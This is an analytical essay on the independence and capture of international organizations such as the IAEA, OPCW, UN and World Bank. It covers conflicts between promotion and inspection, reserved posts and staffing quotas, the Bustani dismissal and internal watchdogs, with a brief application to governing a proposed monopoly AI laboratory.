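The agency's best-known failure, in Iraq, is weak evidence of a conflict between its two tasks, because the rules in practice confined inspectors to what Iraq had declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing amiss, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex. In 1997 the board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places in the states that sign it.

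There is better evidence that promotion can undercut policing. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million of IAEA technical help over about a decade. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that states that received help related to nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The aid may not have been the cause, because a government that already wants a bomb will also ask for such help.

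Defenders of the double task say it persuades many states to accept inspection. The NPT promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Most IAEA members have no nuclear power station and want radiotherapy equipment or help with pests from the agency. For example, it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly by releasing sterile males. An agency that only carried out inspections might look to these members like a police force serving the countries that keep their own bombs. Aid also gives the board something it can withdraw as a penalty. In 2007 it cut 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects, although Iran went on enriching uranium.

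The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is some evidence against this defence. It has 193 members and inspects chemical plants, though its aid programme is small. However, few countries needed its help to build a chemical industry, and its treaty restricts trade with states that don't join. Sellers of nuclear reactors and fuel likewise require inspection as a condition of sale. Access to nuclear technology has probably done more than the IAEA's own aid to get states to accept inspection, and a treaty can promise that access without making the inspecting agency provide it.

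### The American split of 1974

The United States once combined the two tasks at home. From 1954 its Atomic Energy Commission encouraged private nuclear power and regulated it. In 1972 and 1973, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that the commission had dismissed doubts among its own experts. Congress abolished it in October 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to what later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress acted partly out of concern about the conflict between the two tasks and partly because, after the oil crisis of 1973, it wanted a single agency for energy research.

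There are some signs that the split helped. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut because of a mistake in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake, a costly order that a promoter of nuclear power would have been reluctant to give. But two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, most of whose staff had come from its predecessor.

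American reactors ran more safely in the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the accident had also frightened their owners into founding their own inspection body, so the improvement wasn't due to the split alone.

Japan kept the two roles together for longer. One ministry promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator until after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which a parliamentary inquiry blamed partly on collusion between regulators and the operating company. Japan then created a separate regulator. Two countries are too few to prove much, but governments accepted the principle in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires its members to keep regulators effectively separate from promoters. The IAEA, which administers the convention, does not meet this standard itself, although it licenses no reactors.

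### The 1959 agreement with the WHO

Critics think the IAEA's promotional side has also weakened the WHO, whose assembly approved an agreement with the IAEA on 28 May 1959. Under the agreement's third clause, if either organization plans a programme on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest", it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The wording is the same in the draft that the IAEA's board approved in September 1958, which was published in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958).

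An opinion article in The Guardian, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the agreement, argued that the agreement gives the IAEA "an effective veto" over the WHO's work on nuclear power. A campaign called Independent WHO wanted the WHO to revoke the agreement, which it said stopped the WHO from reporting disease caused by radiation. Over seven years, more than 300 of the campaign's supporters took turns standing outside the WHO's headquarters every working day, as Boyer reported in *At atom's mercy*. The WHO denies the campaign's claim and says the agreement neither subordinates it to the IAEA nor affects its independence.

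The WHO has the better case on the text of the agreement alone. The duty to consult binds both organizations equally, and the agreement has no procedure for blocking a programme when they disagree. The clause before the duty to consult preserves the WHO's right to promote and carry out health work "including research, in all its aspects". If the two cannot agree on a revision, either can end the agreement by giving notice by 30 June of any year.

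The critics have a point that the clause is broad. The WHO's agreement with UNESCO requires similar consultation only when there is doubt about which of them is responsible for something. The WHO's agreement with the IAEA also lets each side withhold information it received in confidence.

The critics' best evidence from Chernobyl is the testimony of Hiroshi Nakajima, who led the WHO from 1988 to 1998. He told a documentary-maker that the WHO's tie to the IAEA had delayed publication of the papers from a 1995 conference on the accident. The WHO did publish its own findings and some of the papers soon afterwards. In 1991 an IAEA-led study found no illness that it could attribute directly to radiation, but warned that thyroid tumours in children might increase. The next year, scientists from the WHO's European office, working with Belarusian doctors, reported in *Nature* that thyroid cancer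 in children had already risen sharply.

The estimates of deaths are also evidence against a veto. In 2005 the IAEA, the WHO and other UN bodies jointly announced that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The WHO's own 2006 report estimated up to 9,000 deaths in a larger population in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and its cancer agency estimated about 16,000 for the whole of Europe. The joint announcement did publicize the lowest figure, and the partnership may affect the message in this way rather than through a veto.

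After Fukushima, by contrast, Japan's government complained that the WHO had exaggerated the danger. In 2013 the WHO had estimated that girls exposed as infants in the worst-hit area might have a lifetime risk of thyroid cancer up to 70% higher than the normal risk of about 0.75%.

So the claim that the agreement silenced the WHO is wrong. WHO staff may still have avoided proposing studies that would annoy a partner they must consult, and there would be no record of those studies. But the WHO has also had few radiation specialists, which could explain a lack of ambition just as well.

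### American influence and Iran's complaints

In July 2009 the board chose Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat whom the United States supported, as the next director general, with exactly the two-thirds of votes he needed. That October, American diplomats in Vienna reported that he had told their ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. They reported that he had also said he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent. WikiLeaks published the cable in 2010.

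The cable is good evidence that Amano sympathized with the United States, but it is a diplomat's summary of what a new director told his largest funder. His later conduct is mixed evidence. In 2011 the agency published a detailed account of Iran's past weapons research that relied partly on intelligence from member states, and some former inspectors thought the agency trusted this intelligence too much. But Amano's inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. They continued to report this for a year after President Trump left the deal, when a different finding would have pleased Washington.

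The United States also has influence because it pays about a quarter of the agency's assessed budget and makes the largest voluntary contributions. Governments also lend the IAEA experts at their own expense, as they did with UNSCOM. One part of the agency's work is well protected, the analysis of dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. The agency sends the samples under code to laboratories in several countries, so a laboratory does not know where a sample came from, and a false result is likely to disagree with the others.

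Iran has recently complained about Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi of Argentina. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

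On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An Iranian spokesman complained that certain countries use the agency's reports to build legal cases against others, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026). In November, Iran's mission in Vienna accused Grossi of a double standard on attacks against nuclear sites, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026).

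Grossi answers that the rules bind Iran whatever anyone else has done. He told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June 2025 he had said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, though he did not condemn Israel by name. A few days into the bombing, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. That statement was unwelcome to Israel, and Iranian officials complained that it came too late.

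The public evidence does not show that the secretariat was captured. Western governments drafted the resolutions, but their votes on the board are a formal kind of influence, and the 2025 finding followed a six-year inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran is right that the system is unequal, because Israel never joined the NPT and the agency therefore has no right to inspect its weapons programme. That inequality comes from the treaties rather than from Grossi.

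Grossi does have a personal reason to please powerful states, because he is a candidate for UN Secretary-General and any permanent member of the Security Council can block him. Three of the five opposed him in a straw poll on 30 November, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballot was secret, but he would have to be acceptable to Russia and China as well as to the United States.

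Inspectors have had no access to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The longer this lasts, the more the agency will have to rely on satellite images and intelligence from governments that have taken sides.

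The IAEA was in a much better position in March 2003, when the United States wanted support for its claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. He said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. One of the letters bore the name of a minister who had left office years before its date. ElBaradei also said that the aluminium tubes American officials linked to enrichment were probably for rockets.

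The United States invaded anyway and found no revived programme. In 2005 it opposed a third term for ElBaradei, after *The Washington Post* had reported that American officials were searching his intercepted phone calls for material to use against him. Hardly any other government joined the opposition, and the United States gave way. ElBaradei could contradict his agency's largest funder because his inspectors had spent three months inspecting Iraqi sites, and because the board, rather than the United States, decided whether he kept his job.

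### A body that builds AI and polices everyone else

The IAEA promotes other people's reactors but has never sold electricity in competition with the companies it inspects. *Taking control* proposes that MAGIC both build advanced AI and enforce a ban on others building it. MAGIC would have a much stronger conflict of interest than the IAEA, because every illegal project it looked for would also be a possible rival.

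Such a body would have reasons to be too harsh with outsiders. Its leaders could press for a lower limit on computation whenever another developer came close, or treat an ambiguous data centre as an illegal one. Its inspectors would also see other companies' methods. IAEA staff are forbidden to disclose the industrial secrets they learn, but that rule gives little protection when the inspector's own employer could profit from the secret.

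A body that inspects itself would have reasons to be lenient. Under the IAEA's statute, the agency's inspectors check its own operations. This has hardly mattered, because the IAEA never held the large stocks of nuclear material that its founders expected. At a monopoly laboratory, the inspectors would judge the most advanced AI in the world and report to the person in charge of building it.

States that give up their own advanced AI will want something in return, so the bargain behind the IAEA would still be needed. One treaty could provide for both benefits and inspections but assign them to separate bodies. The inspectorate would find it harder to recruit staff than the NRC did, since only the laboratory would employ people with current experience of the most advanced systems. The two bodies would have to share technical knowledge, but a consultation clause like the one in the 1959 agreement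 would be dangerous if the laboratory could use it to delay its own inspection.

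## Reserved posts, nationality quotas and limits on tenure

Grossi has to keep powerful governments happy because they control the job he wants next. Many senior international officials are in the same position, and governments have developed customs and rules for dividing such jobs among themselves.

### Posts held by custom

Every president of the World Bank has been an American citizen and every managing director of the IMF has been a European, though neither founding treaty requires this. The executive boards choose the heads by majority vote, and the United States and the European members together have close to half the votes, so a candidate from elsewhere has little chance. In 2012 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a 25-year veteran of the Bank, lost to the American candidate, Jim Yong Kim, a doctor and university president.

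The custom has even prevailed over a written rule. In 2019 the European candidate for the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, was 66, and the IMF's by-laws barred the appointment of anyone aged 65 or over. The members abolished the age limit and she got the job.

At the UN, nationals of the Security Council's permanent members have similarly held the top posts in particular departments. French nationals ran peacekeeping from 1997 and Americans ran political affairs from 2007, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, which covers the period to 2024. From 2007, five Britons in a row ran humanitarian relief, and four Chinese nationals ran economic and social affairs. Russians have led the counter-terrorism office, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the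 UN* (2024). Ban Ki-moon gave several of these posts to particular countries when he became Secretary-General in 2007, and his successor, António Guterres, kept the arrangement.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation counted at least 30 senior posts in which two or more people of the same nationality had served since 2007. The repeated nationality was American in 13 of them and British in five. Political influence does not explain every case. Three Nepalis in a row have commanded the peacekeepers on the Golan Heights, probably because Nepal supplies many of the troops.

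The General Assembly objected to such monopolies in resolution 46/232 of March 1992. It resolved that, "as a general rule", nobody should succeed a compatriot in a senior post and no state or group of states should monopolize one. The Assembly cannot enforce this rule. The Secretary-General makes the appointments, and any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him a second term. Since 2023 he has had to explain to the Assembly each year how he chose the heads of UN bodies, which may embarrass him but does not prevent him from breaking the rule.

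A reserved post is not in itself capture, since a French head of peacekeeping may serve every member well and the other members know about the arrangement. But the holder owes the post to one government and may want another job from it later. The custom also limits the Secretary-General's choice to people whom that government is willing to offer. Research on more than 1,600 senior UN appointments from 1950 to 2022 found that populist governments were more likely to put forward under-qualified people, but only if they led powerful states.

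### Who gets the senior jobs

The economists Paul Novosad and Eric Werker recorded the nationality of the people in the UN's 80 or so most senior posts in each year from 1947 to 2007. They divided each country's share of the posts by its share of the world's population. By this measure the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's people and held 4.3% of the senior posts. The United States, Canada and Britain each had a ratio of at least 1.7. China held about 1% of the posts on average.

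Americans held over 30% of the posts in the UN's first years. Their share fell until about 1980, but citizens of other rich democracies took most of the posts they lost. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still had 47% of the posts, although their share of the world's population had fallen from 18% to 12%.

Novosad and Werker also found that a country's dues predict its share of posts much better than its population does. But dues follow the size of the economy so closely that the data can't show whether governments are paying for posts or getting them because they are powerful. The most reliable predictor over time was investment in diplomacy. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

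Holding a large share of the posts is poor evidence that a country has captured the UN. Sweden holds a large share, and few people think it runs the organization. Other governments may accept Nordic officials because they expect them to be fair. The study also shows who held the posts but not what they did. Novosad and Werker asked two consultants with long UN experience to grade each post by importance, and the grades made little difference to the results. Still, a government that wants to influence where peacekeepers go needs only one well-chosen post.

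### How the UN calculates a country's share of staff

For ordinary professional staff the UN has a formula, which it calls the system of desirable ranges. The formula gives recruiters a minimum and a maximum number of staff for each member state, but it doesn't reserve particular posts for anyone. According to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018), it covered 3,600 posts at the end of 2017 and divided them in three ways:

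- 40% (1,440 posts) equally among the 193 members, which gives each 7.46
- 55% (1,980 posts) in proportion to dues
- 5% (180 posts) in proportion to population

A country's three shares add up to the midpoint of its range. The range extends 15% above and below the midpoint, or 4.8 posts either way if that is more. The upper limit is never less than 14 posts.

India, for example, then paid 0.737% of the dues and had nearly 18% of the population of all the member states. It got 7.5 posts for being a member, 14.6 for its dues and 32 for its population, which makes 54. Since 15% of 54 is about 8, India's range was 46 to 62 posts. The same calculation gives very different results for the United States, which paid 22%, and Tuvalu, which paid 0.001%:

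| Country | Membership | Dues | Population | Midpoint | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 | 435.6 | 7.8 | 450.9 | 383–519 |
| India | 7.5 | 14.6 | 32.0 | 54.0 | 46–62 |
| Tuvalu | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3–14 |

India had four times as many people as the United States, but the midpoint of its staffing range was about an eighth of the American one. The system therefore gives the largest payer a claim to the most staff. The UN says it added 1,289 posts to the calculation in January 2024, so the current ranges are higher.

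One large gap in the formula's protection against capture is that it counts a junior economist and a department head as one person each. The United States would be officially underrepresented with 350 nationals in these posts, even if Americans ran half the departments. The General Assembly considered proposals to weight posts by salary in 2005 and 2010 but did not adopt them. A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a similar method that gives each post points according to its grade.

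The second gap is that the formula leaves out most of the staff. It excludes translators and interpreters, people on peacekeeping missions, and everyone whose post depends on voluntary contributions. In 2017 it covered fewer than one in ten of the Secretariat's employees. Even among the staff it covers, 57 countries had too few nationals or none in 2022, by the United Nations' count.

The head of an agency can also affect whom it recruits. A study of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 found that a country's share of the staff rose significantly when one of its nationals was in charge.

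### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

The United States accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while Washington was preparing its case for war.

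Bustani refused to go, so in March the United States put a motion of no confidence in him to the OPCW's executive council. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of the whole council and got only 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special conference of all members, where abstentions did not count towards the result. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him. According to Bustani, the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, had threatened to withhold its money if he stayed.

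Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, a court in Geneva that hears staff disputes for many international organizations. The OPCW argued that the court had no jurisdiction, because the dismissal was a political decision and the director-general was not a member of staff. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges rejected both arguments and annulled the dismissal. They reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if members could dismiss a head whenever they liked. The judges accepted that members might remove a head for grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the head's defence, and Bustani had received no such hearing.

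The ILO Administrative Tribunal found that the conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and that the official reasons were "extremely vague". It did not decide whether the American complaints were true, and it did not mention Iraq. I think this was probably capture. Although members voted for the dismissal, they broke the organization's own rules to satisfy one state.

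The judgment vindicated Bustani but came too late to protect the OPCW. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for a year, and Bustani did not ask to return. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005 and €50,000 for the injury he suffered. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members shared the cost of giving the United States what it wanted.

### Why security of tenure matters

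The OPCW's process for choosing Bustani was largely sound. Members appointed him and then renewed his term without a dissenting vote. He lost his independence because they could dismiss him halfway through the renewed term, and because abstaining was the safest course for governments that did not want to annoy Washington. A careful selection procedure is of limited use if a powerful member can have the director dismissed two years later.

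Ordinary staff need protection too. In the early 1950s UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American employees who had refused to tell a US Senate subcommittee whether they were communists. A UN tribunal ruled in favour of 11 of them in 1953. The United States opposed paying them compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse payment.

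The Soviet Union also controlled its nationals by lending them to the UN for fixed periods, so these officials knew that their careers depended on Moscow. In 1985 a US Senate committee, not a neutral source, claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the Secretariat were intelligence officers.

### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW requires nearly all its professional staff to leave after seven years. This does not apply to language staff or to clerical and other support staff. The limit was meant to prevent a permanent bureaucracy from forming, to keep bringing in people with recent technical knowledge, and to give more countries a turn at filling posts.

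Members have gradually loosened the limit because the organization loses expertise under it. In a November 2023 decision, they acknowledged that the limit might keep staff from working as well as they could (OPCW, 2023). They allowed the director-general to keep up to ten people at a time for up to three extra years. A proposal to rehire former staff failed at the time because some governments feared it would leave even fewer openings for underrepresented regions, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023).

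In March 2025 the executive council accepted rehiring after all. Up to 20 former employees at a time may now serve a second seven years, normally after at least three years away, according to the OPCW (2025). The council will review the change in 2027.

These decisions concern expertise and geography, but a limit on service also affects independence. It stops a government from keeping a loyal official in place for 20 years and officials from building up too much personal power. But a weapons specialist in her sixth year at the OPCW needs another job, and the obvious employers are her government's ministries and laboratories, so she has a reason not to offend them. Nobody appears to have measured how often this changes what staff do. The new rule on rehiring also gives former employees who hope to return a reason to stay on good terms with the director-general, who decides which posts they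 can apply for.

A seven-year limit on tenure would be riskier at a monopoly laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues propose barring departing scientists from similar work elsewhere. If the laboratory also made them leave after seven years, they would have to abandon their field in mid-career, and a government that quietly offered them something better could ask for a lot in return.

### The search for a Secretary-General in 2026

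Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. In practice the Council chooses, and a candidate needs nine votes and no veto. The Assembly has tried to make the process more open. Candidates must publish a vision statement, disclose who funds their campaign and answer questions in webcast sessions, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*.

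Seven candidates for UN Secretary-General were standing when the Council held its first straw poll, an informal vote, in July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Selection Process for Next UN Chief Begins* (2026). Latin America had a strong claim to the post because of an informal rotation among regions. The next Secretary-General also had a good chance of being the first woman in the post, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. Massoud's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) reported that an American envoy said in October that merit should decide the matter, rather than rotation or gender.

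The Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, produced no winner. In these polls members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed", according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Two permanent members had also opposed her on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates received eight votes in favour and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her, ABC News reported.

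Straw polls are not formal votes, so no permanent member has vetoed anyone, but the effect is much the same because the Council will not recommend a candidate who faces a certain veto. The ballots are secret, so the public does not know which governments are blocking whom or what they might accept to stop. When the Council chose Guterres in 2016, there was speculation that Russia and China would expect senior posts in return. The webcast sessions let everyone judge the candidates, but they do not reveal this kind of bargain.

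By 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a successor to Guterres, who was due to leave on the 31st. Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter has no provision for a deadlock. Some diplomats thought one of the under-secretaries-general might act as caretaker. Permanent members hold several of those posts by custom, so a deadlock they caused could put one of their own nationals in charge.

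One proposed reform is to give the UN Secretary-General a single, longer term. The term is now five years and can be renewed. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have called for one term of seven years. The Charter does not fix the length of the term, so this would not require amending it. A Secretary-General who could not be reappointed would have less reason to please the permanent members once in office, but would still need their approval to be appointed. Any promises made during the campaign would also apply for longer.

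### Which rules prevent capture

Reserved posts, quotas and regional rotation share out jobs among governments. This can make an organization more acceptable to its members but does little to control what officials do. A mixed staff might deter secret favours, because an American who bends the rules has to worry that a Chinese colleague will notice. But UNSCOM had a mixed staff, and by Ritter's account its inspectors on loan from governments briefed those governments when they went home.

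Rules that make officials less dependent on governments offer better protection. Officials limited to a single term don't have to seek reappointment, and those who receive a salary and pension from the organization have less need of favours from their home governments. Protection from dismissal works only if a court can act in time. Bustani would have been much harder to remove if a tribunal could have kept him in office until it had heard his case.

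The same protection would shelter a head who was abusing the job, so a monopoly laboratory would need an independent body that could hear misconduct charges quickly. The founders would have to set it up before anyone was accused. They would also have to think differently about quotas. Three engineers from one country would be a serious danger if they could copy the model weights without anyone else's help, even though it might not matter if a third of the laboratory's staff came from that country.

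## Watchdogs inside international organizations and what they have achieved

José Bustani could take the OPCW to a tribunal because he had worked for it, but a villager who loses her land to a dam partly funded by the World Bank has no such tribunal. She usually can't sue in an ordinary court either, because international organizations are largely immune from lawsuits. Since the 1990s, these organizations have set up more internal watchdogs. Each watchdog investigates the organization that pays it, so their record is evidence of whether insiders can restrain an organization's leaders or its strongest members.

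### How far immunity protects an organization

Governments gave international organizations immunity partly so that no host state could control them through its courts. That immunity also protects organizations that do harm. When Haitian families sued the UN in New York over the cholera outbreak, an American appeals court ended the case in 2016 without considering whether the UN had been negligent.

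The US Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Budha Ismail Jam and others who fished and farmed nearby said the plant had ruined their livelihoods. The IFC ignored its own watchdog's finding that the IFC had broken its rules, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), an Inter Press Service article by the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter.

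*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (IFC) depended on how to read a 1945 law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" in American courts as foreign governments. Foreign governments were almost completely immune in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activities. The IFC argued that it still had the immunity that governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 1 that the IFC's immunity had shrunk along with that of governments (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

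The ruling did not help Jam and his neighbours. The exception applies only to lawsuits based on commercial activity with a close enough link to the United States, and the lower courts decided that theirs was based on conduct in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. The ruling also does not affect the UN or the IMF, whose treaties grant them broader immunity.

Watchdogs also help organizations keep their legal immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity partly because its workers had another way to complain. The *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), from a task force advising the World Bank's board, lists support for legal immunity among the benefits of the Bank's watchdogs. This gives organizations a reason to have a watchdog, but not necessarily to make it strong.

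### Four bodies compared

When people say a World Bank project has harmed them, the Bank's Inspection Panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office studies how well the IMF has done its work. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits and investigates UN departments. The World Bank and the IMF hire private accounting firms to audit their accounts, while the UN has a Board of Auditors made up of the heads of three national audit offices.

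| | Inspection Panel | IMF evaluation office | OIOS | UN Board of Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | Executive board | Executive board | Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | General Assembly |
| Who pays | World Bank; the board sets the budget | IMF; the board sets the budget | UN, including some bodies that OIOS audits | UN |
| Who may complain | People a project has harmed | Nobody; the office chooses its subjects | Anyone | Nobody; it plans its own audits |
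| What the public can read | Investigation reports, after the board has considered them | Evaluations, after the board has discussed them | Most audit reports, but few investigations | Annual reports on the accounts |
| Who must act | Management, under a plan the board approves | Management, under a plan the board approves | Department heads; the Secretary-General decides on discipline | Heads of the audited bodies |

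The World Bank's Inspection Panel has the best protection against officials being influenced by the prospect of their next job. Its three members serve a single term and can never work for the Bank afterwards. But the Panel needs the board's approval to investigate, and unlike comparable watchdogs, it cannot recommend a remedy. It had a budget of $5.4 million and ten open cases in the 2026 financial year.

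The Panel received 186 complaints between 1994 and May 2026, by Bradlow and Hunter's count. Some had large effects. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road in Uganda after residents complained that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. In 2000 the Panel found that Bank staff had broken several policies in preparing a Chinese project to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers on land used by Tibetans and Mongols. China then gave up the Bank's $40 million and said it would fund the project itself. The Panel's finding went against a powerful borrower, but the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had opposed the project from the start.

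Other complaints brought no remedy. The Panel found that the Bank's failures had contributed to harm from a road in Bolivia, but according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*, the people affected say they have received nothing.

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined all 2,270 complaints made to 16 such watchdogs at development lenders up to 2022. Of the closed complaints, 15% led to a commitment to put something right, and 10% led to a commitment that the lender or its client carried out. Among eligible complaints, the figures were 46% and 31%, which are fairer measures because many complaints fall outside a watchdog's remit. Accountability Counsel represents complainants and may judge the lenders harshly, but action in about a third of eligible cases is still more than complainants get from a court that refuses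 to hear them.

The IMF's evaluation office does not help individual complainants, but it has been frank about powerful members. In 2011 it reported that IMF staff had missed the coming financial crisis partly because many felt limited in how much they could criticize the largest shareholders. In 2016 it reported that staff had worked on the euro crisis outside the usual channels and that the office could not locate some sensitive documents. The office has published more than 30 evaluations, but it may not interfere in current lending, so its criticism comes years after the IMF has lent the money.

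The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) exists largely because of American pressure. Congress withheld part of US dues until the General Assembly created the office in 1994. Its most productive unit was a temporary procurement task force, set up in 2006, which reported about 20 significant corruption schemes involving contracts worth more than $630 million. Some governments objected to its treatment of their nationals, and the task force closed at the end of 2008. In 2010 the departing head of OIOS, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining the office by blocking her from appointing a former head of the task force as chief investigator. Ban's staff said she had failed to follow the rules on considering women for the job.

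### The World Bank board overrules a watchdog

The IFC has a separate watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which can start an investigation without the board's approval. It is larger than the Inspection Panel, with a budget of about $15 million and 46 open cases. The board's actions in 2026 showed that the CAO's independence achieves little without the board's support.

In 2022 the CAO began looking into six Cambodian microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, after borrowers complained of predatory lending. IFC managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023 and then relented, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). The CAO concluded that the IFC had failed to follow its environmental and social policy and that this had harmed borrowers. Managers replied that the policy did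 not cover this side of microfinance.

The board sided with the managers. In its statement of 24 June (IFC, 2026), it said there had been "no policy noncompliance", though it approved help for the 18 complainants, such as easier repayments. The CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day. In July the board ordered the CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones, pending a discussion of the policy. CAO (2026) listed ten affected cases.

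The board has a real argument for deciding what the policy means, because it approves the policy and someone must make the final decision. But it ruled on the meaning only after the watchdog had found against management, and then applied that ruling to people who had already complained. It could have let the finding stand and clarified the policy for future loans. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called the decision unprecedented and a "coup". There is no public evidence that any one member state was behind the decision.

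The decision came two weeks after the World Bank (2026) announced that it would merge the CAO, the Inspection Panel and a separate mediation service into one body. The Bank said the merger would make it simpler to complain, affect no pending cases and leave the new body independent of management. The new body's detailed rules did not yet exist, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). It will have a single head, although Bradlow and Hunter had argued for keeping a three-member panel for investigations because three people are harder to pressure than one.

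### The Doing Business affair

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked about 190 economies each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised good rankings to investors and resented bad ones.

In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. The Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital at the time, and China's support mattered. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) that Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the ranking, and that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had asked staff to look for ways to improve it.

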